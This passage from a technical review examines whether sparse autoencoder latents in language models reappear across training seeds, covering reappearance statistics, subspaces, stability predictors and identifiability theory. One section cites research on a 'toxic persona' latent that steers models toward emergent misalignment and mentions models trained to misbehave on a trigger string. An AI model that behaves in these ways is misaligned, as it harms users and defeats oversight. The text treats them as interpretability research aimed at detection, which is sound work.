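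The same pattern held for two other language models and for ReLU SAEs, whose strict matches on Gemma-2-2B rose from 28% to 47%. The results are very sensitive to the cut-off. For BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of latents passed at a cut-off of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. When the cosines are low, agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is also weak evidence that two latents have the same meaning. In one pair with an average cosine below 0.2, one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

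These figures probably do not measure seed dependence in Paulo and Belrose's sense, because the runs seem to have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give the index numbers of three matched pairs from their ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In two of the three, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights, the chance that a given latent's partner has the same number is 1 in 16,384 for the narrower SAEs in the study and 1 in 65,536 for the wider ones, so two such matches in three examples would be extremely unlikely. Shared starting weights would explain them, because latent 2782, for example, would have begun in the same place in both SAEs.

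Paulo and Belrose had encountered the same problem in an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Researchers at Google DeepMind told them that every SAE in the collection they used had started from the same seed, so the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

Starting every run from the same weights would tend to raise the overlap, because latents that move little during training stay close to their counterparts, and a dead latent might hardly move. This could be part of the reason ReLU SAEs already had 28% strict matches at 5 million tokens, compared with 2% for BatchTopK SAEs. The figures might well be lower if each run had new starting weights.

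The role of training length is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and used each selected activation once. These statements seem incompatible, because in batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, the experiment varied the amount of training as well as the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge under ideal conditions, but one condition is that the best solution is unique, which more data cannot guarantee.

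## Which features return and how much they matter

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained enough SAEs to estimate how often each latent returns. They then tested how much the latents that rarely return contribute to the language model's predictions.

### Reappearance probability

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. The data order was the same for all 96, so only their starting weights differed.

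One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its latents, the researchers count how many of the other $N$ SAEs contain a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and divide by $N$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the latent's reappearance probability. A latent is unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05 and stable if it is at least 0.95. With 95 comparison runs, an unstable latent has at most 4 matches and a stable one has at least 91.

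The large number of runs makes the labels more reliable. With 95 comparisons, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has practically no chance of landing in either group. With only two, it would match in both a quarter of the time and in neither another quarter. Even with 95, the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, and a latent with a true probability of 0.1 has about a 3% chance of counting as unstable.

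The estimates had a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of latents were stable, 9.8% (roughly 1,600) were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell between the cutoffs. The mean was about 0.75, so one would expect about 75% of latents to match between two of these SAEs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but their SAEs were twice as wide and used a different model and site, and their latents had to match on encoder vectors as well. One-to-one matching produced nearly the same set of matched latents as nearest neighbours, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

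### Sparsity rules, layers and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other kinds of SAE at the same layer and width. HierarchicalTopK, which the previous comparisons did not include, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
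| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's ranking but not with Song and colleagues'. However, the ReLU SAE reconstructed less accurately than the TopK SAE, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 10.8% at about the same number of active latents. Among TopK SAEs, a larger $k$ improved reconstruction but made more latents unstable.

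JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 but had about a third as many unstable latents, so the table does not show a fixed tradeoff between stability and reconstruction. Some of the instability comes from the TopK rule itself, and an analyst can avoid part of it by using a different rule and allowing a few more active latents.

The unstable share also depends on the SAE's layer. In a separate comparison of TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10, and it was 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The figure for GPT-2's layer 7 was 9.8% in the main experiment, so small differences between settings are weak evidence. Width had no consistent effect. Quadrupling it reduced the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 8.8%, but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6.2% to 46.8%.

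As the researchers increased the training data for the main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, or some 1,300 latents. The stable share kept rising, though more and more slowly. At this layer, at least, the last 8% did not settle even with more than a hundred times the largest reduced budget used by Ghosh and colleagues. Their finding that latents keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off might suggest that all latents would settle with enough data.

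### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the content of the two groups by having a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe each latent from 15 passages, then testing each description on 14 new ones. Descriptions of stable latents scored higher, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them as in the other group.

Typical unstable latents responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word or surnames beginning with "Hart". Typical stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to", to "no longer" and similar negations, or to words about peace and calm. Among latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones.

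These proportions change abruptly near the cutoff. For latents with a reappearance probability between 0.05 and 0.10, just above the unstable group, "phrase" already appeared in 20.5% of descriptions. Only 220 latents fall in that range, but the jump suggests that latents that almost never return are a distinct group rather than the low end of a gradual decline.

GPT-5 could detect the difference. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, it sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the labels meant. Someone with a single SAE could use the descriptions as a rough warning sign of instability. The difference is between groups and doesn't hold for every latent, since the researchers' examples of stable latents include one for words starting with the letter L. A good description doesn't prove that a latent is stable either, because the same pipeline gave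 high scores to SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

The next experiment measured how much the reconstruction and the language model's predictions depend on each group. A direct comparison would be unfair, because stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The researchers compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents. For a given number $N$, the procedure has these steps:

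1. Draw $N$ stable latents at random and, separately, $4N$ unstable ones.
2. Run the SAE on text that it did not see in training, and set the drawn latents to zero.
3. Decode what remains and calculate its explained variance.
4. Put this reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
5. Repeat with ten random draws for each $N$ and average the results.

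Removing latents also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could by itself worsen the predictions. The researchers therefore ran a second version that rescaled each vector to its length before the removal.

Removing $4N$ unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and made prediction only modestly worse. Removing $N$ stable latents did much more damage on both measures. The fourfold ratio makes this a fairly strong result. Based on average frequencies, $4N$ unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often in total as $N$ stable ones, so how often latents are active can't alone explain why the unstable ones matter less. Stable latents reach very high activation strengths more often, which probably explains part of the gap.

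Multiplying the number of latents in each group by their average frequency gives about 38 stable latents and about 3 unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token. Ignoring every unstable latent in this SAE would therefore leave out less than 5% of the active latents.

Unstable latents can still be useful. When the researchers built a dictionary from frequently returning latents and trained it a little further, some of those latents drifted towards directions that were less likely to reappear, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

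### Latents that matter for rare behaviour

An average over ordinary web text can hide a large but rare effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unstable latent is active on one token in a million and that removing it raises the prediction loss by 5 on those tokens. The average loss would rise by 0.000005, which is too little to notice. Sampling latents at random has a similar weakness, because a few important latents among 1,600 will rarely make up much of the sample.

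*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing nine TopK latents chosen for their role in a task cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random latents with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. An analyst who tested only the random latents would have wrongly concluded that latents of that frequency and strength hardly matter for this task.

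A single latent can also strongly influence behaviour that AI developers want to prevent. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave harmfully in many situations after further training on one narrow task. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the latent that was most effective at steering a model towards it. The researchers named this the "toxic persona" latent, and it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual latents in four open-weight models. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to up to 62% in models that had behaved well, and lowered it to near its original level in misaligned models.

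None of this shows whether these latents would return under a new seed, and the masking experiment cannot settle it because it did not look at any particular behaviour. The latents might well be stable, since a villainous character is a much broader concept than a three-letter word fragment. A direct test would find the latents that most affect a given behaviour, then retrain the SAE with new seeds to estimate how likely each one is to reappear.

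The spelling-based latents might matter too. If someone had trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a particular string, an investigator would want a latent that responds to a few letters. Such cases may matter in use even if they are rare in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events too unlikely to observe during development will occur with some regularity once a model is widely deployed. A behaviour that appears in one of every 10 million responses would probably not turn up in a test of 100,000, but would occur about 100 times a day in a service that gives a billion responses daily.

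In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". Their evidence supports using stability to decide which latents to trust as recurring units, but not deleting unstable latents before searching for rare failures.

### Different latents in the same subspace

If a latent fails to return, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have described the same part with different vectors. To illustrate the second case, suppose SAE A has the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while SAE B has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The cosine between a vector in A and one in B is at most 0.67, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and both reconstruct the activation (3, 3, 3) exactly when each latent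 has a strength of 3.

On other activations, one SAE would do better than the other. A can rebuild (3, 0, 0) with a single latent at strength 3, but B cannot, because it would need strengths of 2, −1 and 2, and latents cannot be negative. The ambiguity can therefore persist only where neither set of directions fits the activations clearly better.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in the decoder vectors of their GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies, using the effective rank. The calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions and how much the vectors spread along each one. If $p_k$ is the share of the spread that belongs to direction $k$, then

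$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

When $K$ directions share the spread equally, the effective rank is exactly $K$. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes this for the same kind of measure. With two directions and shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the effective rank is about 1.75.

The unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still most of the residual stream. Their effective rank was about 65% of this model's 768 residual stream dimensions, or roughly 500, compared with about 81%, or roughly 620, for stable latents. The researchers compared equal numbers of latents from each group, since more vectors tend to fill more dimensions.

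In the second test, the researchers checked whether the unstable latents occupy the same dimensions in every SAE. They found the $r$ perpendicular directions that best describe the decoder vectors of one SAE's unstable latents, then measured what share of the squared length of another SAE's unstable decoder vectors lies along those directions. They compared this with the share that the second SAE's own best $r$ directions capture. Averaged over all pairs of the 96 SAEs, the first SAE's directions captured nearly as much as the second SAE's own.

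The comparison with the SAE's own directions makes this result informative. A high share alone would prove little, because 500 random directions out of 768 would capture on average 65% of the squared length of any set of vectors.

In a third test, which doesn't depend on choosing $r$, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder vectors, then applied it to a different SAE. It did almost as well there as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its positive guesses that are right, levelled off at around 0.7. Labelling every latent as unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable latents evidently point towards a recognizable part of activation space that is much the same under every seed.

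A small synthetic model in the same paper produced this pattern from a shared low-dimensional space, but the researchers caution that other mechanisms may be at work in real SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest a related cause. They show that models arrange some concepts along curves or surfaces, such as a loop for the days of the week. An SAE can cover such a shape with latents that each respond to one stretch of it, and the boundaries can go in many equally good places. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly concern spelling, which less obviously forms a smooth curve. Still, several of these latents have descriptions that combine unrelated word fragments, as one would expect if each latent were an arbitrary mixture of directions from a shared space.

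Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the result as an example of how an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at another. They advise researchers to treat the choice of unit (a neuron, latent or subspace) as a hypothesis to test. For unstable latents, the reproducible unit would be the subspace. But a subspace of some 500 dimensions explains very little until someone finds smaller, meaningful groups within it. Bhalla and colleagues try to find such groups by searching for latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict.

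### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to learn which latents are stable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single SAE. They trained three TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 latents and a different seed, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the smallest model they used. A latent counted as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs, and as unstable if it had none in either. They left out latents that matched in only one.

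They then calculated six statistics for each latent and trained a classifier on them. The AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen stable latent a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. With $k = 64$ and 1 billion training tokens, the AUROC was 0.869 for all six statistics together and 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

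| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Error added by removing the latent | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean strength when active | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It was the best single predictor, although removing mean strength reduced the classifier's performance slightly more than removing crowding did. Activation frequency did not improve the classifier when it already had the other five predictors.

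That last result seems to conflict with the usual view, summarized in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, that frequent latents tend to be stable and rare ones vary. Song and colleagues also found much lower similarity among rare latents. But Lim and colleagues excluded any latent active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. This cutoff would have excluded all of the rarest latents in Song and colleagues' data, where similarity dropped most. Stability may therefore be lower for very rare latents but vary little with frequency among the rest.

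The labels from only two comparison runs are much noisier than those from 95 runs, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it is. When Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs and required agreement with all four others, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, where it scored within about 0.01 of one trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It then reached 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 small itself. A classifier trained on an early checkpoint of the SAE also did poorly on a late one (0.697). The method saves work, but only after someone has trained a similar SAE with several seeds and labelled its latents.

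The statistics can predict stability even when few latents are stable. After 50 million training tokens, only 15% of the labelled latents were stable, and a classifier trained and tested at that checkpoint reached 0.937. Prediction was weaker at $k = 256$, where all six statistics together reached 0.708 and frequency alone reached 0.599. Only 3.4% of latents were stable at $k = 256$, compared with about 64% at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were dead, and even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Since these activations have just 512 dimensions, an SAE with 256 active latents is barely sparse, which leaves its directions loosely constrained.

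### Crowded latents and the subspace account

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that attract latents in every run, and that many isolated latents arise by chance from the starting weights. They had expected isolated latents to return more often, because an isolated direction seemed like one that every SAE would have to find, whereas a crowded region seemed to offer many interchangeable choices.

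A less interesting explanation is that a latent in a crowded region is easy to match because many vectors lie nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other SAE's dictionary. The rotation preserves the dictionary's crowded and empty regions but removes any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance (0.501).

They also compared when matched latents are active. Across the test tokens, a stable latent's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match and at most 0.03 with that of its second-best match. The correlation with the best match was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should have been most common. So the matched latents respond to the same inputs, and the high cosines are not a by-product of dense packing.

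Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against one use of the subspace account, the idea that a stable latent merely matches some arbitrary direction in a shared subspace. It does count against that idea, but it concerns latents that have a match, while Gerasimov and colleagues' claim is about latents that have none. Both can be true if stable latents return individually and unstable ones only as a group.

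Unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, yet Lim and colleagues found them more isolated. Both results can be true because effective rank and crowding measure different things. A hundred perpendicular vectors occupy only 100 of 768 dimensions, but none of them has a close neighbour. A large number of tight clusters pointing in all directions would fill the whole space, and every vector would be crowded. Measuring crowding and effective rank on the same SAEs would be a better test than comparing GPT-2 at layer 7 with Pythia-70M at layer 3. Both studies also kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably makes latents easier to match.

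Latents that respond to the same inputs may still affect the model differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li compared the effects of matched latents directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Each setting had 2,560 pairs.

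| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

In these settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but some pairs with cosines that high still failed, including two in five at layer 6 of DINOv2. These were ReLU SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

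Li also tried to replace latents that had no strong match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. At most 11 of these replacements passed in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 attempts. The two SAEs could still share a subspace. In the three-dimensional example, A and B span the same space, but no fixed weighting of B's contributions equals the contribution of A's first latent on every activation. An analyst who edits a model by removing one unstable latent therefore can't expect to reproduce the edit with another seed's dictionary, even if both dictionaries span the same subspace.

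## When a unique set of features exists: theory and synthetic data

Retrained SAEs can disagree because they had too little data, because training didn't find the best dictionary, or because several dictionaries achieve the same minimum loss on the activations. More data would fix the first problem and a better optimiser would fix the second, but neither would fix the third. A dictionary is identifiable if ideal data and perfect optimisation would return it every time, apart from the order of its latents.

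These causes are hard to tell apart in a real language model. The steady rise in strict matches that Ghosh and colleagues found with more tokens looks like the effect of a shortage of data. But about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more data probably won't fix those. They could come from local optima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results, or from the lack of a unique answer. Comparing losses doesn't settle this, because two SAEs with the same loss might both be optimal or both be stuck at equally mediocre local optima. Theory and synthetic data, where the researcher knows the right answer, make it easier to separate the causes.

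### When two runs must converge

Ghosh and colleagues compare an SAE trained on a full set of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the two end up with the same encoder and decoder directions, up to a reordering of the latents. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Common objective: both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and give activations the same weight.
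- Statistical consistency: with enough data, the average loss on the sample is close to the average over all possible activations, for every setting of the SAE's weights.
- Optimisation consistency: as the data grow, training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on the sample.
- Identifiability: all SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same features, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

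The proof is short. Let $R$ be the average loss over all possible activations and $R^*$ its lowest value. Let $a$ be the largest gap between $R$ and the loss on the sample, and $\eta$ the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. The trained SAE $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a + \eta$$

The gap $a$ counts twice because the sample might make the trained SAE look better than it is and the best SAE look worse. Identifiability implies a minimum penalty $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the least extra loss of any SAE whose features are at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from the best ones. If $2a + \eta$ is smaller than $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the trained SAE must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For example, if $a$ were 0.01 and $\eta$ were 0.02, the trained SAE's loss would be within 0.04 of the lowest, so it couldn't have features that add 0.05 to the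 loss. Both runs are close to the same dictionary, so they are close to each other. The argument bounds each run separately, so it also applies to two seeds on the same data.

Ghosh and colleagues don't say which assumption fails for language models. The runs in a seed experiment share an objective by design, and statistical consistency is plausible with billions of tokens, but the optimisation assumption is more doubtful. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an idealised version of the problem becomes convex, so every local optimum is global, if the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations. A million activations would require about 500 billion latents.

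Identifiability is the most doubtful of the four, since more data and compute can shrink $a$ and $\eta$ but not raise $\Delta$. If a different dictionary reaches the same loss, $\Delta$ is zero and the proof gives no guarantee. A very small $\Delta$ is almost as bad in practice. Removing unstable latents from the GPT-2 SAEs barely changed the explained variance, so the loss can't depend much on the exact directions of those latents.

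### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

Mathematicians studied sparse descriptions long before SAEs, and they separate two questions. The first is whether, for a given dictionary, there is only one way to write an activation using at most $k$ latents. The second is whether only one dictionary could have produced a given set of activations.

Whether codes are unique depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of decoder vectors that are linearly dependent. Vectors are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is zero. If two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give such a sum of at most $2k$ decoder vectors. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are therefore unique if the spark is greater than $2k$.

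The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have spark 3, because no two lie on the same line but all three lie in a plane. With $k = 1$, every code is unique. With $k = 2$, the activation (1.2, 1.6) has at least two codes: the third latent at strength 2, or the first two at strengths 1.2 and 1.6.

Checking the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers often use its coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two different decoder vectors. Codes are unique if

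$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this allows up to five active latents. The bound is too strict to be very useful for real SAEs. Any 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions include at least two with an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more, so the bound can never guarantee unique codes for more than 14 active latents. The GPT-2 SAEs in the main reappearance experiment used 64. Their codes may still be unique, because low coherence is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. Vectors in general position in 768 dimensions pass the spark test for $k$ up to 384.

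A unique dictionary also requires varied data. If two features always occur together at the same strengths, the activations contain only their sum, and no method could recover their separate directions. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, some activations lie along its direction, which makes it possible to identify.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose two dictionaries of width $n$ both pass the spark test and both reconstruct a set of activations exactly from codes with at most $k$ latents. There is a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes varied enough to guarantee that the two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scale of their vectors.

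For a width of 16 and $k = 3$, that is 940,800 codes. In a test of this size with only 50,000 samples, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the known features almost perfectly, so an SAE needs far less data than the theorem requires. For a width of 16,384 and $k = 20$, the settings of their most consistent SAEs on Pythia-160M, the number is about $10^{133}$.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. TopK fixes the number of active latents, training reduces the reconstruction error, and if the encoder can recover any sparse code from the activation that code produces, the dictionary must pass the spark test. However, the theorem requires zero error, and TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on GPT-2 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem explains why sparsity can make features unique even when they outnumber the dimensions, but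 it doesn't prove that any real SAE has found a unique set.

### A circle with many equally good dictionaries

A circle is the simplest case in which the codes are unique but the dictionary isn't. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. One dictionary has three decoder vectors, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A second has the same vectors rotated by 60 degrees, to 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

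Every activation lies between two neighbouring vectors in each dictionary, or exactly on one, so it is a sum of at most two latents with positive strengths. If it is $\varphi$ degrees past one vector, the strengths are $\sin(120° - \varphi)/\sin 120°$ for that vector and $\sin\varphi/\sin 120°$ for the next.

| Activation at | Strengths, first dictionary | Strengths, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
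| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.15 and 0.58 | 0.58 and 1.15 |
| 60° | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first dictionary uses less total strength for some activations and the second uses less for others, but both average 1.65 over the circle. Both also reconstruct every point exactly, so they have the same loss with either a TopK rule or a penalty on total strength.

Yet no latent in one dictionary has a close match in the other. Each vector is 60 degrees from two vectors in the other dictionary and 180 degrees from the third, so its highest cosine with any of them is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the overlap is zero, even though both dictionaries span the same plane. PW-MCC, by contrast, would be 1, its maximum, because it ignores the sign of a cosine and each vector can pair with its exact opposite.

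An SAE's single-layer encoder can't calculate these strengths exactly, but the solution still isn't unique. Rotating the encoder and decoder together gives a new SAE with the same loss, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. Matches between seeds are worst when the rotation is 60 degrees. If each seed produced a random rotation, a latent would have a match with cosine similarity above 0.7 about three-quarters of the time.

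The ambiguity disappears if the activations bunch up at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because the first dictionary then needs only one latent for each cluster. For a language model, the ambiguity therefore depends on whether its concepts look more like clusters or circles. Even the days-of-the-week loop that Bhalla and colleagues describe might have a natural dictionary, with one latent for each day, if it consists of seven tight clusters. A concept that varies smoothly, as the time of day might, would have no natural dividing points. The reproducible unit would then be the whole curve, and we would expect seed dependence even from a perfectly trained SAE.

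### What recent theories assume

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that features can be unique even when their number is unknown. They allow for splitting, in which another dictionary divides one feature into several pieces that add up to the original. Their theorem requires that each activation contain only a few features, that each feature be reasonably strong when present, and that the feature directions be nearly perpendicular.

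It also requires that features seldom occur together. For any two features, the share of one's occurrences that also contain the other must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, the limit was 1/16, or about 6%, and recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. With 16,384 features, the limit would be 0.8%. Features in language often exceed this limit. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs, so if a model has a feature for each, the dog feature occurs in 100% of the labrador texts.

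Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of their training method recovers all the features in data of this kind. The proof assumes random Gaussian features and fixed biases, and it makes the latents' outputs so small that the latents don't affect one another's training. A standard SAE is very different, because its latents jointly reconstruct the same activation and each one's training depends on the others.

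Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simple SAE without biases. They show that its best solution is unique and recovers the true features if the features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one, and if no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity.

The condition on cosines limits how many features the theorem can cover. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ vectors can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative. In GPT-2's residual stream, where $d = 768$, the theorem therefore covers at most 1,536 features, less than a tenth of the latents in a typical SAE.

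When features are less rare, this kind of SAE can miss them. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features have directions 120 degrees apart, as in the circle, and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's weights match the true directions, but the features' contributions to the activation partly cancel, so its latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Two SAEs could learn the same correct directions and both miss two of the three features in this activation.

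Dorrell makes no assumption about how the activations arose and asks which dictionaries could be optimal if each activation gets its best possible code and the loss penalizes total strength. Two features can remain separate if each still varies over its full range while the other is off. Independent features meet this condition, but a general feature and a special case of it don't.

The dog example shows why. Suppose a model adds the direction (1, 0) for any dog and (0, 1) for a labrador, so a labrador text has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs a total strength of 2 for that text. If it replaces the labrador latent with one along (1, 1), it needs only 1.41. Other dogs need a strength of 1 in both cases, and both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with one latent for labradors and another for all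 other dogs. This is feature absorption, and in this case it is the better solution to the training objective rather than a failure of training.

Dorrell checked these conditions on an existing SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the SAE on French text, German text or code, so the test isn't trivial to pass. Passing it does not show that the latents are the model's own features, since a dictionary distorted by absorption would pass too.

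Making the dictionary wider doesn't solve the problem under this loss. If an activation needs two latents, a new latent pointing at it would reconstruct it with less total strength. On the circle, going from three evenly spaced latents to six lowers the average strength from 1.65 to 1.10, and going to twelve lowers it to 1.02. Dorrell shows that in the limit an optimal solution can have a separate latent for each activation, although activations along the same ray from the SAE's bias can share one. The penalty alone therefore doesn't provide a natural width at which splitting should stop.

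### Synthetic data with known features

In synthetic data, researchers choose the true features and can compare them with what an SAE learns. Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between seeds indicates how well SAEs recover the true features. They generated random feature directions, combined a few at a time to make activations, and trained SAEs from different starting weights. They then measured how closely the SAEs matched each other, using PW-MCC, and how closely each SAE matched the true directions, using the same kind of average.

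The table shows results for TopK SAEs whose $k$ matched the true number of active features, which was 3 in the first row and 8 in the others.

| True features | SAE width | Similarity to true features | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the width was right, agreement and recovery rose together during training and ended at about the same level. Standard ReLU SAEs reached only 0.63 on recovery in that setting. With too few latents, both scores fell. When 80 latents have to cover 800 equally common features, the data do not favour any particular set of 80, so there is no unique answer even though the features are well defined.

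With twice as many latents as features, recovery stayed high while agreement, measured by PW-MCC, dropped to 0.77. Part of the drop occurs because PW-MCC averages over all 160 latents, including the 80 spares, while the recovery score counts only the best 80. An analyst who saw only the PW-MCC would underestimate how well each SAE had found the true features.

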